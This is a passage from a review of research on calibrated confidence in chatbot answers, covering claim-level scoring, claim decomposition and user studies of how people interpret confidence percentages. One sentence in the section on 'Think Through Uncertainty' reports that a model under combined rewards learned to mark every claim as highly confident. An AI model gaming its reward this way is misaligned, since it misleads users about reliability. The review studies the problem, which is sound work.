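*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* shows why these two approaches can give different results for the same model. The first compares the confidence for a whole answer with the share of its claims that are right. The second compares the confidence for each claim with how often claims given that confidence are right. Suppose every answer has five claims marked 100% and five marked 80%, and the only wrong claim is always one marked 100%. The average confidence is 90% and 90% of the claims are right, so the calibration error for answers is 0. But only 80% of the claims marked 100% are right, and all of those marked 80% are right, so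 the calibration error for claims is 20 points.

The paper measured this on small models from 2024, using GPT-4o to split and check the answers. It took each claim's confidence from the share of extra sampled answers that supported it. The calibration errors for two of the models were:

| Questions | Llama 3 8B, by answer | Llama 3 8B, by claim | Mistral 7B, by answer | Mistral 7B, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
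| Biographies | 5.6 points | 10.0 points | 8.5 points | 13.7 points |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 3.0 points | 8.5 points | 2.5 points | 8.4 points |
| WildHallu (subjects from real chats) | 7.8 points | 11.1 points | 10.3 points | 12.7 points |

Confidence also changed within an answer, which a single percentage cannot show. When models judged their own claims, their confidence tended to fall towards the end. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, it was lowest in the middle.

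### Where one claim ends and the next begins

The share of claims that are right depends on how someone splits the text into claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If someone splits the sentence into four claims (he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic), two are right and the sentence scores 50%. If they split it into two claims (he was a French mathematician, and he was a philosopher and food critic), both are wrong and it scores 0%.

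Wanner and colleagues applied six methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies, which twelve language models had written about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography that the original text supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScore changed too. An answer with one false claim scores 95% if it is split into 20 claims and 97.6% if it is split into 42. Some methods can also count a mistake several times, because they produce a series of claims in which each repeats the last and adds a detail.

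The researchers recommend the method that produces the most claims faithful to the text, since small claims make errors easier to locate. But it is hard to say when to stop splitting claims. None of the methods split Alfred Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year. If one had, a date with only the day wrong would have scored two out of three instead of zero out of one.

Splitting can change the meaning of claims as well as their number. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives an example where the splitting model rewrites a claim about an actor's birth so that it states a different date, which makes the original text look more accurate than it was. Splitting can also remove context, so a checker who sees only "He was born in 1949" can't tell who "he" is. *DnDScore* (2024) compared verdicts on short claims with verdicts on the same claims after a model had added context. Verdicts changed from true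 to false only 3.26% of the time, and where they changed from false to true, a name had often replaced a pronoun.

Some text contains no checkable claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark* classified 2,484 of its 2,907 sentences as facts, 258 as opinions and 64 as instructions. Other researchers score whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. In *LoVeC* (2025), each sentence gets a factuality score between 0 and 1. The same ambiguity remains within each sentence, because "90%" beside a sentence could mean that the sentence is probably right or that most of it is right.

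The whole-answer percentage doesn't have this problem. If the splitter adds nothing and leaves nothing out, all the claims are right exactly when the text is right, however many there are. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the same rule on single claims, which typically contained two to four smaller facts, and accepted a claim only if a source document supported every fact in it. Checking the facts separately took two to four times as long as checking the whole claim at once and didn't consistently improve the verdicts. Under this all-or-nothing rule, though, a slip about one side effect counts as much as a wrong verdict on safety. OpenAI's category of "major" errors is a compromise, but someone has to decide what is major.

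### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid counting claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, they judge a text by the forecasts readers make after reading it. For example, if a chatbot's note on a patient gives a 75% chance of deconditioning (physical decline from inactivity) and a 25% chance of asthma, a doctor who reads it can forecast the diagnosis with those probabilities. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts that reader makes from its text are calibrated.

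The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, in two steps.

1. They had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised the paragraphs and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, such as "I estimate the band was Alt-J with 90% confidence, Blur with 5% confidence". They then fine-tuned the model on these summaries.
2. They used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that helped a simulated reader answer a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

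The question in this example was which band sang "No Distance Left to Run", and the right answer is Blur. A reader who follows the summary gives Blur 5%, so the reward is ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. A summary that gave the two bands equal chances would earn ln 0.5 ≈ −0.7. A model that can't tell which band is right therefore does better by saying so.

On trivia questions, human readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 0.163 after the first step and 0.116 after the second. The model was at least as accurate as a version trained only to be factual. The researchers also tested it on 500 biographies, a task it hadn't trained for, and measured calibration claim by claim. The error was 0.266, better than after the first step alone (0.301) but still a typical gap of about 27 percentage points. They noticed that their models made more vague but correct claims, which raise a claim-based accuracy score without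 giving the reader more information.

Under this definition, the percentage now refers to the event "the reader's answer to a question is right", and the reference class is the questions that readers go on to ask. A mistake about side effects won't affect the measured calibration if patients only want to know whether they can take the two medicines together, but it will if some of them ask about side effects. Band and colleagues used questions from existing quizzes as a stand-in for readers' questions and acknowledge that a more representative set would be better. They also told readers to ignore what they already knew, but in ordinary life a pharmacist and a patient might make very different forecasts from the same text.

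### Recent work on claim-level confidence

Researchers have since focused on giving each claim its own confidence level. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) extract claims of at most 15 words and score each by combining agreement across samples with the model's own assessment. They then correct the scores using answers that someone has already checked.

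Abbasli and colleagues got mixed results from claim-level scoring. They say it reduced calibration error on factual questions, and for GPT-4o the error on trivia questions was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for an ordinary correction applied to whole answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, their results table gives 0.200 for the claim-level method and 0.046 for the model's uncorrected token probabilities. The trivia answers were mostly short, so they weren't a good test of what splitting answers into claims adds. On questions built around misconceptions and false premises, the GPT-4o error was 0.412 for claims and 0.118 for the ordinary correction, because the model made fluent, confident claims that were systematically wrong. They conclude that such questions need outside evidence or active cross-examination.

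Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before it writes an answer. They train it in stages because, when they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the easiest way for the model to increase its reward was to mark every claim as highly confident.

- The model first learns to produce relevant claims in the right format.
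- It then sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence levels, and learns to prefer the better calibrated one.
- Finally, it earns 0.4 for each right claim and loses 0.6 for each wrong one. This training leaves out the words and numbers that express confidence, so that it doesn't disturb what the model has just learned.

Under this reward, a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, another set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136.

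The finished system drops claims below a chosen confidence and prints the confidence beside those that remain. Dropping claims can greatly change the percentage for the whole answer. Suppose eight of the ten claims about the two medicines are 98% likely to be right and two are 58% likely, with independent errors. The average is 90%, and the chance that the whole answer is right is 29%. Removing the two weaker claims raises that chance to 85%, but the user may lose something important, such as a warning about kidney disease.

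The score that decides which claims stay isn't always a probability. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a claim scores highly if it closely resembles a retrieved document that resembles the question, and the cut-off comes from answers that a model has already checked. A score of 0.9 here measures similarity, so printing it as "90% confident" would be misleading.

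Another approach puts the uncertainty into the wording. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to hedge each assertion according to how rarely other sampled answers contradict it. The wording is "very likely" for 80% to 90% agreement and "certain" above 90%, so it follows the repetition reading. Even if agreement matched accuracy exactly, an answer with ten independent "certain" claims, each 95% likely to be right, would be entirely right only about 60% of the time. The tests used short questions, and at least 98% of the answers in the main dataset contained a single assertion, so it is unclear how well the method would work on longer answers.

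### Displays that mark each part

A display can reduce the ambiguity by showing which words a score refers to. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested such displays on 208 IBM employees in two experiments of 104 people each. It left out scores for whole responses because earlier research had found that users disliked them and didn't find them helpful for spotting errors.

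Each participant saw a question, a response and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain response first, then saw six versions of it with factuality scores. The scores ran from 0 (red) to 1 (green) and showed how closely each part agreed with the source. The scores applied to either phrases or single terms, and appeared in one of three styles: colouring all the text, colouring only the low-scoring parts, or underlining each part and printing its score. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and the researchers wrote the response so that about half of it was wrong. The second used a medical question and a human resources question, with errors inserted into responses from a language model.

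Participants rated how much they trusted the AI system and how easy it was to check the response, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Display | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
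| Phrases with printed scores | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Low-scoring terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with printed scores | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

When participants in the second experiment ranked all seven versions, the display that coloured every phrase did best, with an average rank of 2.56. Plain text (5.14) and terms with printed scores (5.16) did worst. The evidence that marking helps people check a response is weaker. In the first experiment, three designs were significantly easier to check than plain text. In the second, none were, and colouring or scoring every term made checking significantly harder. Long answers most need claim-level scores, but the scores can also crowd the text. The responses in the second experiment had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first, and one participant complained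 that the numbers made the text difficult to read.

Almost every design raised average trust, although the responses still contained the same mistakes. Do and colleagues suggest that trust became better calibrated. People who had first thought the response inaccurate trusted the system more once it flagged the errors, and those who had first thought it accurate trusted it less. This is plausible, but the second group had only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Everyone saw the plain version first, so the order could explain some of the increase. The study measured opinions, not whether people found more errors, and participants had a reliable source beside the response, which chatbot users often lack.

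The scores were also better than a real system could be relied on to produce. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned them by hand. In the second, they calculated how similar each part was to the original, correct response, and had to adjust the colour scale because most of the scores were high. A phrase with the wrong number of hours between two medicines could score high because it was so similar to the right one.

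A claim-level display mainly helps the user with the two medicines by letting them find the score for the verdict. A score of 99% on the verdict and 70% on the advice about breakfast is much more useful than 90% for everything. But an answer with ten phrases in the same reassuring green, each 90% likely to be right, could still have a 35% chance of containing no mistakes. Do and colleagues didn't ask participants to estimate that chance from the coloured phrases, so their experiments can't show whether people would notice how far it falls below the individual scores. A developer could print a separate figure for the whole answer beside the claim scores.

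## Surveys and interviews on what people take a percentage to mean

A separate figure for the whole answer helps only if users understand that it applies to the whole answer. Researchers have studied what people take percentages to mean in weather forecasts since at least 1980, and later in advice about medicines. They have only recently begun to study how chatbot users interpret them.

### Rain

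Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means, and offered three answers:

- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region;
- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

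About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "days", which is what meteorologists mean. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third of people did, and "time" was the most popular answer. When asked for the least appropriate answer, people in every European city chose "days" most often.

If the percentage in a rain forecast refers to the share of days like tomorrow that have rain, tomorrow may stay dry. If it refers to the share of the area or of the day that will get rain, then it will certainly rain, and only the place or the hour is unknown. Similarly, if a chatbot's 90% refers to the share of its claims that are correct, at least one of those claims is certainly wrong.

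Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, most people correctly restated 30% as "3 in 10" or odds of 7 to 3 against rain, but they differed on what was being counted. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

Experience with percentages helped only a little. American forecasts have included them since 1965, while Greek newspapers and broadcasters did not use them at the time of the 2002 survey. People who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts were more likely to choose "days", but the correlation was 0.2. Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website, for instance, explained a chance of 30–70% as "In some places", which suggests the "region" answer.

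In a study published in 1980, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, what a 30% chance of rain means. Of these, 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, and 39% chose the answer the researchers counted as correct, a 30% chance at any particular point in the area. Another 3% chose rain for 30% of the time, and 3% chose rain over 30% of the area. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people misunderstood which event the probability referred to. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people are also confused because the forecast doesn't state its reference class, meaning what the 30% is a percentage of. They also note that the two popular answers were longer and more carefully worded than the others, so an answer's popularity may depend partly on how the questionnaire words it.

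A later German survey also found that most people misread the forecast. In 2017, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig put the question to a representative sample of 1,004 people, as reported in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*. Only 23% chose "days" and 47% chose "area", whereas Berliners had preferred "time" in 2002. Among 144 employees of the German weather service with relevant training, 21% chose "area".

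These misreadings may do little harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an errand with about an hour's walk. The average was 55.9% for people who had chosen "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". The order makes sense, because someone who thinks rain is certain has more reason to carry an umbrella, but the largest gap is about 5 points.

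One likely reason is that the three readings imply about the same chance of getting wet on a short walk. If it will rain for 30% of tomorrow, or in 30% of the region, someone who doesn't know when or where it will rain has roughly a 30% chance of getting wet. People may also have learned from experience what a day with a 60% forecast is like. Many respondents felt they knew what the forecast meant but couldn't explain it.

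### Side effects of medicines

A psychiatrist used to tell patients that if they took the antidepressant fluoxetine, they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten of his patients developed one, but he eventually discovered that many patients expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he began to say that three to five of every ten patients reported a problem, patients were less anxious about taking the drug.

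In *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (2012), Gigerenzer and Galesic reported a survey of 190 people in Berlin about the psychiatrist's original sentence. They tested each person's numeracy, or skill with numbers, with 12 questions and split the sample into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each reading.

| Reading of "30–50% chance" | Aged 18–35, higher numeracy (74 people) | Aged 18–35, lower numeracy (43) | Aged 60–77, higher numeracy (21) | Aged 60–77, lower numeracy (52) |
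|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% of patients will have sexual problems | 78 | 65 | 38 | 33 |
| Patients will have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters | 8 | 9 | 33 | 33 |
| Patients will find sex 30–50% less enjoyable | 6 | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| Something else | 8 | 14 | 19 | 13 |

Gigerenzer and Galesic conclude that numeracy made next to no difference and that the fault lies in how professionals communicate risk. The table only partly supports this. Among younger people, 78% of the more numerate chose the intended reading, compared with 65% of the less numerate. This 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the survey is compatible with no effect of numeracy or with an effect of 30 points. Among older people, the more numerate also chose the intended reading more often, by 5 points, but this difference is even less certain because only 21 older people were in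 the more numerate half.

The claim is most convincing for the misreading that the psychiatrist found, in which people thought of their own sexual encounters. The share who made this mistake was 8% and 9% in the two younger groups and 33% in both older groups, so numeracy seems not to have protected anyone from it. Age made a much larger difference than numeracy. About 74% of the younger people chose the intended reading, compared with 34% of the older ones. Even among the more numerate younger people, 22% chose something else.

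Gigerenzer and Galesic found the same ambiguity in other health information. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public that condoms are "85-98% effective" at preventing pregnancy, without naming a reference class on that page. The remaining 2-15% could refer to the occasions when a woman has sex, women who rely on condoms, defective condoms, or men who don't know how to use them. Other websites make the class clear by giving the number of women in every 100 who have an unplanned pregnancy in the first year of using a method. That figure would mean little without the time period.

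Gigerenzer and Galesic argue for frequency statements because they make clear what is being counted. A sentence such as "three to five of every ten patients report a problem" has to mention patients, so listeners don't have to guess what the number is a proportion of. Gigerenzer and Galesic also say that people understand such statements easily. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a success rate for a named set of answers.

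The case is plausible, but the survey tested only the ambiguous sentence, so it can't show how many people would have understood the psychiatrist's new version. His patients were less anxious after the change, but that doesn't mean they were better informed. Gigerenzer and Galesic suggest that optimists can hear "three to five out of ten" and assume those patients will be other people.

They add that naming the class is necessary but not sufficient, because some patients misinterpret a risk even when they know the reference class. They cite research on how women understand the lifetime risks reported by genetic tests. The class named in a frequency statement may also not be a useful one. The psychiatrist's figure covers everyone he prescribed the drug to, and a particular patient may be much younger or healthier than most of them.

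### Eight interviews about chatbots

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked chatbot users what they thought a confidence level meant. They ran three studies in the United States between March and June 2025, starting with hour-long online interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly.

The interviewees saw pictures of a conversation on a phone in which a user asks a chatbot about a medicine's side effects. The chatbot gave its first reply with high confidence and its second with low confidence. The researchers showed this confidence in four ways: as "high" or "low", as 85% or 30%, as a symbol that the user could open for more detail, and through the wording of the reply, for example "reliable sources agree". They asked the interviewees which designs they preferred, what they thought the labels were based on and how they would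 use them.

All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence would tell them. The table uses the earlier reply about a painkiller and a blood pressure tablet, which contains ten claims, to illustrate the readings that Warren and colleagues found.

| Reading | What "90% confident" would mean |
|---|---|
| Probability of being correct | There is one chance in ten that the reply is wrong |
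| Share of the answer that is accurate | Nine of the ten claims are right |
| Share taken from the source | Nine of the ten claims come from the page that the chatbot cites |
| Already checked | The chatbot has verified the reply |
| Agreement among sources | Most of the sources on these medicines agree |

The last three readings concern where the answer came from and what the system did before displaying it. If 90% is the share of the reply taken from the source, the figure could be accurate even if everything copied from the source is false. One interviewee took confidence to mean that the reply was "accurate to what the source said", which leaves open whether the source was right.

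The "already checked" reading is the furthest from a probability. One participant said that when a chatbot says it is very confident, it means "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. It is unclear how 85% would differ from 90% on this reading. Warren and colleagues expect people who interpret 85% this way to check less than people who interpret it as an 85% chance of being right. That seems likely, but the interviews did not record how much people checked.

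Several participants changed their interpretation during the interview. Warren and colleagues take this as evidence of competing mental models, or ideas of how the system works. These participants may instead have had no settled idea and come up with an interpretation each time a question required one. Either way, a designer could not rely on them to read the number in a particular way.

The pictures may also have suggested some of the answers. One design described high confidence as agreement among reliable sources, and a later one included an explanation that the confidence rating depended on the quality of the sources. People who had seen these designs might be more likely to connect confidence with sources than people who saw only a percentage. The interviewers also asked what the labels were based on, which invites people to think about evidence.

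Developers can most easily measure a chatbot's success rate over similar questions or a test set, and how often it would repeat its answer. None of the readings in the table is either of these. Someone who takes 90% to be the probability of being correct may still find a success rate useful, but someone who takes it to be a measure of source quality would misunderstand the success rate.

Most participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because they seemed more exact, although some said a percentage was vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated it. One wanted percentages for complex questions and for anything about health, where he would want the figure to be 100%. Others described confidence as a guide to how much checking to do. Many participants also wanted to see sources so they could judge for themselves why an answer had received its score.

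Eight people can show that a reading exists but not how common it is. If four of eight randomly chosen users held a reading, the 95% confidence interval for its share among all users would run from about 16% to 84%. If one user in ten holds a reading, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight would hold it. This group wasn't a random sample, and three of its members were 16 or 17. Age groups differed greatly in the Berlin survey, so this group's answers may not apply to older users.

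### What 1,000 users said they wanted

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its response. For health or medical advice, 79% rated this important, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday information, and 42% for role-playing and games.

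Few people seemed to ask chatbots how confident they were, though. Asking for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. The most common were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had said on the internet. Of the 1,000 respondents, 39 said they never checked answers and 14 said they always did.

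These results are compatible, because people may want a warning about uncertain answers without wanting to ask for one every time. They may also doubt that a chatbot can assess itself, since 81% remembered receiving false or inaccurate information from one in the previous 30 days. But the survey can't show what the 79% expected to learn about medical advice, because the researchers didn't ask what a confidence level means. Some respondents might have wanted the chance of an error, and others an assurance that the chatbot had consulted good sources.

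### An experiment with 5,151 people

In the third study, Warren and colleagues tested whether confidence levels and sources change how people judge an answer. The 5,151 participants were also American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, how to calculate the acceleration of a block, or what dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure, to give. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

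The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six displays:

- no indicator;
- a label giving high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a confidence level of 85% or 30%;
- icons for the sources;
- icons for the sources and a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Participants rated how accurate the answer was, whether they had enough information to judge it, how much they would trust the chatbot and their overall impression. After the researchers told them whether the answer was right, they rated their trust and overall impression again. All ratings were on scales from 1 to 5.

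Before people knew the truth, they gave answers shown with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. That gap is much smaller than expected if people took the indicators to be chances of being right. Someone who turned 85% and 30% directly into positions on the scale would choose 4.4 and 2.2. The averages include labels and sentences as well as percentages, but the researchers found no evidence that the effect of confidence depended on the type of indicator.

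The effect may be so small because participants ignored the indicator, relied on their own judgement of the answer, or understood confidence as something other than the chance of being right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked participants what they thought the indicator meant. Their own judgement wasn't much help, since they gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

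The percentages had the lowest trust ratings of the six displays, significantly below those for confidence labels and source icons, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The differences were again small, at about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, because half of the answers the researchers prepared were wrong.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. This is partly to be expected, because someone who knows whether an answer is right learns nothing more about it from an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

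The confidence level should still affect how much people trust the chatbot next time, since a wrong answer marked 30% comes with a useful warning that one marked 85% lacks. Warren and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, and the size of this difference depended on whether the answer was right. They conclude that confident mistakes reduce trust in a system more than unnecessarily cautious right answers do.

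Part of this difference may come from how it was measured. High-confidence answers generally started with higher ratings, so trust in them had further to fall. Each participant also saw only one answer, which can't show whether a system's confidence levels are calibrated. Someone who had seen 50 answers marked 85% would have a much better reason to change their opinion of the system.

People rated the medical answers lower for accuracy and trust than the others, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues say that confidence indicators also appeared to work less well for medical questions, where survey respondents most wanted them. The evidence that the indicators worked less well there is weak, because the paper's analysis of the accuracy ratings found no significant interaction between topic and confidence.

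The researchers note that the participants had no decision to make and saw only a static picture. People might pay more attention to an 85% if they were about to take the medicine. Experiments that measure reliance can test this more directly.

### What users of other AI systems thought

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) interviewed 30 people, all with or studying for a graduate degree, after they had used a program that assigns topics to medical articles. One version of the program displayed its confidence as a percentage, and the researchers asked how people used it. A video told participants that a figure near 100% meant the system was highly confident and a figure near 50% meant it was highly unsure.

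Eight participants still struggled to interpret the figures. One could see that 95% was more persuasive than 60% but didn't know how much a one-point difference mattered. Some seemed to read 50% as "somewhat confident". Two people rejected correct topics because the program's confidence was close to 60%. These users were well educated and had just watched an explanation, so the study fits Gigerenzer and Galesic's warning that explaining a percentage may not be enough.

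The trouble with 50% comes partly from where the scale starts. The program assigned a topic only if its confidence was above 50%, so 50% was effectively the bottom of the scale. But a chatbot that gives 50% confidence to one of a hundred possible illnesses has found a strong candidate. A user who sees only the percentage can't tell how much better than a guess the answer is.

The video also explained the system's confidence without saying how often the system was right at each level. The system assigned the wrong topic to half of the articles in the study, yet its confidence was above 50% for every article. The percentages therefore overstated its success rate on these articles, and a participant who understood the video perfectly could still have trusted the system too much.

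Meyers, Murry and colleagues, in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, analysed written comments from 130 people who had checked a program's labels for photographs of cats and dogs. On each screen, people had 15 seconds to correct any wrong labels on 15 pictures. A green border meant the program's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower.

The researchers asked about accuracy, reliability and strategy, not what confidence meant, but one participant came close to defining it. They wrote that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong 95% of the time. This person had worked out a success rate for each colour, like the "days" reading of a rain forecast. They could do this because the task had ten rounds and the researchers reported people's performance after each one.

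Some participants used a version of the program with better calibrated confidence. They remarked more than four times as often as the others that the program was accurate when it was confident, so it seems people can notice calibration if they see enough results. Some people in both groups didn't understand the difference between the program's reliability and its accuracy, which suggests that printing "90% reliable" instead of "90% confident" wouldn't solve much.

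### Where rain is a poor guide to chatbots

In all three fields, some people replaced the intended meaning with one of a few alternatives.

| Percentage of what? | Rain | Side effects | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate cases | Days like tomorrow | Patients who take the drug | Not among the interviewees' readings |
| Parts of one case | Tomorrow's hours, or places in the region | One patient's sexual encounters | Statements in one answer |
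| Experts or sources | Meteorologists who expect rain | Not among the options | Sources that agree |
| Strength or amount | Amount of rain | Loss of enjoyment | Not among the interviewees' readings |

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that when a percentage comes without a reference class, people supply one from their own perspective. Someone planning tomorrow thinks about the hours of the day, a patient thinks about their own sex life, and a chatbot user would naturally think about the answer on the screen. The explanation fits all three fields, although the evidence for chatbots is much thinner.

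Unlike a chatbot's confidence figure, a chance of rain has a standard meaning. Meteorologists don't always define it in the same words, but they check forecasts by counting the days on which it rained, so researchers can say it is a mistake to read the percentage as the share of the region that will get rain. Warren and colleagues had no such standard for judging their interviewees' answers. Reading a chatbot's percentage as the share of its claims that are right would be a mistake if the developer meant the chance that the whole answer is right, but correct if the figure came from a method like FActScore, which counts the supported claims in an answer.

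People also find out whether it rained. A user who takes the two medicines and feels fine learns little about whether the chatbot's other claims were right, such as who should ask a doctor first. Several small models state 95% or more for nearly every answer, so their users can't compare how answers at 95% and at 60% turn out. Rain forecasts cover a much wider range, so people can learn when to carry an umbrella even if they can't define the percentage.

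The umbrella result therefore gives only limited reassurance. It would apply best to a user who needs one claim from the reply about the two medicines, such as the verdict on safety. If "90% confident" means that nine of the ten claims are right, and the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, the verdict has a 90% chance of being right. If it means that the whole answer has a 90% chance of being right, the verdict has at least that chance. For a user who needs every claim to be right, the chance is zero on the first reading and 90% on the second.

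The "already checked" reading doesn't apply to weather forecasts, because nobody can check today whether it will rain tomorrow. A chatbot, however, could have looked up the facts before answering. A user who sees 90% and assumes it did so has a reason not to ask a pharmacist, and can't tell from the percentage alone if that assumption is wrong.

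## Experiments on how people act on displayed AI confidence

Most experiments on displayed confidence measure reliance, which is how far people adopt an AI system's advice in their own decisions. Two users who see "90% confident" under the reply about the two medicines might both decide not to ask a pharmacist, though one thinks the reply has a 90% chance of being right and the other thinks the chatbot has already checked it. These experiments would record the same result for both users. Researchers can learn about the reference class from such an experiment only if they tell participants which answers the percentage covers, or let them see enough right and wrong answers to work out a success rate.

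### The system's accuracy and its confidence in one answer

Some displays show a system's stated accuracy, its overall success rate, next to its confidence in one answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, illustrate their experiment with a model that has a stated accuracy of 60% and a confidence of 0.9 in one prediction. Both figures would be true if the model gave 90% to a fifth of its predictions and 52.5% to the rest, and was right at those rates, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.6. The 60% covers all the model's predictions, and the 90% covers only the fifth that includes this one. The 90% is therefore the better guide to this prediction, provided that it is calibrated.

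Participants responded to both numbers, but in different ways. The table gives the effect sizes that Rechkemmer and Yin calculated for four measures of trust. Each effect size is roughly the share of the variation in responses that a factor explains.

| Measure of trust | Effect of confidence | Effect of stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.007 |
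| Switching to the model's answer | 0.005 (not significant) | 0.008 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.035 |

Confidence had by far its largest effect on belief and no clear effect on agreement or switching, so an experiment that recorded only decisions would have missed most of its influence. Stated accuracy had a small effect on every measure. It could be sensible for people to consider accuracy, because there is some reason to doubt a displayed confidence of 90% when the system is right only 60% of the time.

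Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, also showed people both an AI's confidence in each verdict and its overall accuracy. Their 373 participants judged whether short personal stories, such as an account of a car accident, were true. A fictitious AI lie detector gave its verdict on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with positions near the ends meaning high confidence, and participants answered on an identical slider. The detector was 54% accurate for one group and 89% for the other.

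The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so high-confidence verdicts were right no more often than low-confidence ones. When the weaker detector's slider was near +50, its verdict was right only about 54% of the time. The best policy was to ignore the confidence and go by the detector's accuracy, although this wasn't in the published instructions. Participants gave some weight to accuracy. When the detector called a story a lie, their own verdicts were on average 22 points more trusting than the detector's if it was the weaker one, and 17 points more trusting if it was the stronger one.

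Loconte and colleagues also report that people deviated more from the detector the more confident it was, and interpret this as rejection of confident judgements. But their measure exaggerates the rejection. Someone who always places their slider halfway between the middle and the detector's position would differ from a verdict of −5 by 2.5 points and from a verdict of −45 by 22.5 points, despite following both equally. The results are better evidence that people are reluctant to accuse others of lying, because deviations grew with confidence when the detector called a story a lie but stayed about the same when it called a story true.

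Participants would have done better to copy the stronger detector, which had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling true stories from lies, compared with their 0.76. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found in an online fact-checking experiment that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimate how precise their own information is. People might also undervalue a high stated accuracy and overvalue a low one, which would make 95% and 60% seem more alike than they are.

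People who believe an AI system is more accurate also tend to give its advice more weight, even when its accuracy isn't stated beside each answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that people in 160 photographs were over 21, with recommendations from an AI system. The weights they gave to the AI and to themselves add up to 1, and the AI's weight was 0.0034 higher for each percentage point of accuracy they believed it had. Someone who thought it was 90% accurate would therefore give it about 0.14 more weight than someone who thought it was 50% accurate. This is a correlation, and people who lean towards AI advice may also be more likely to say the AI is accurate.

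### Whether people notice that the numbers are off

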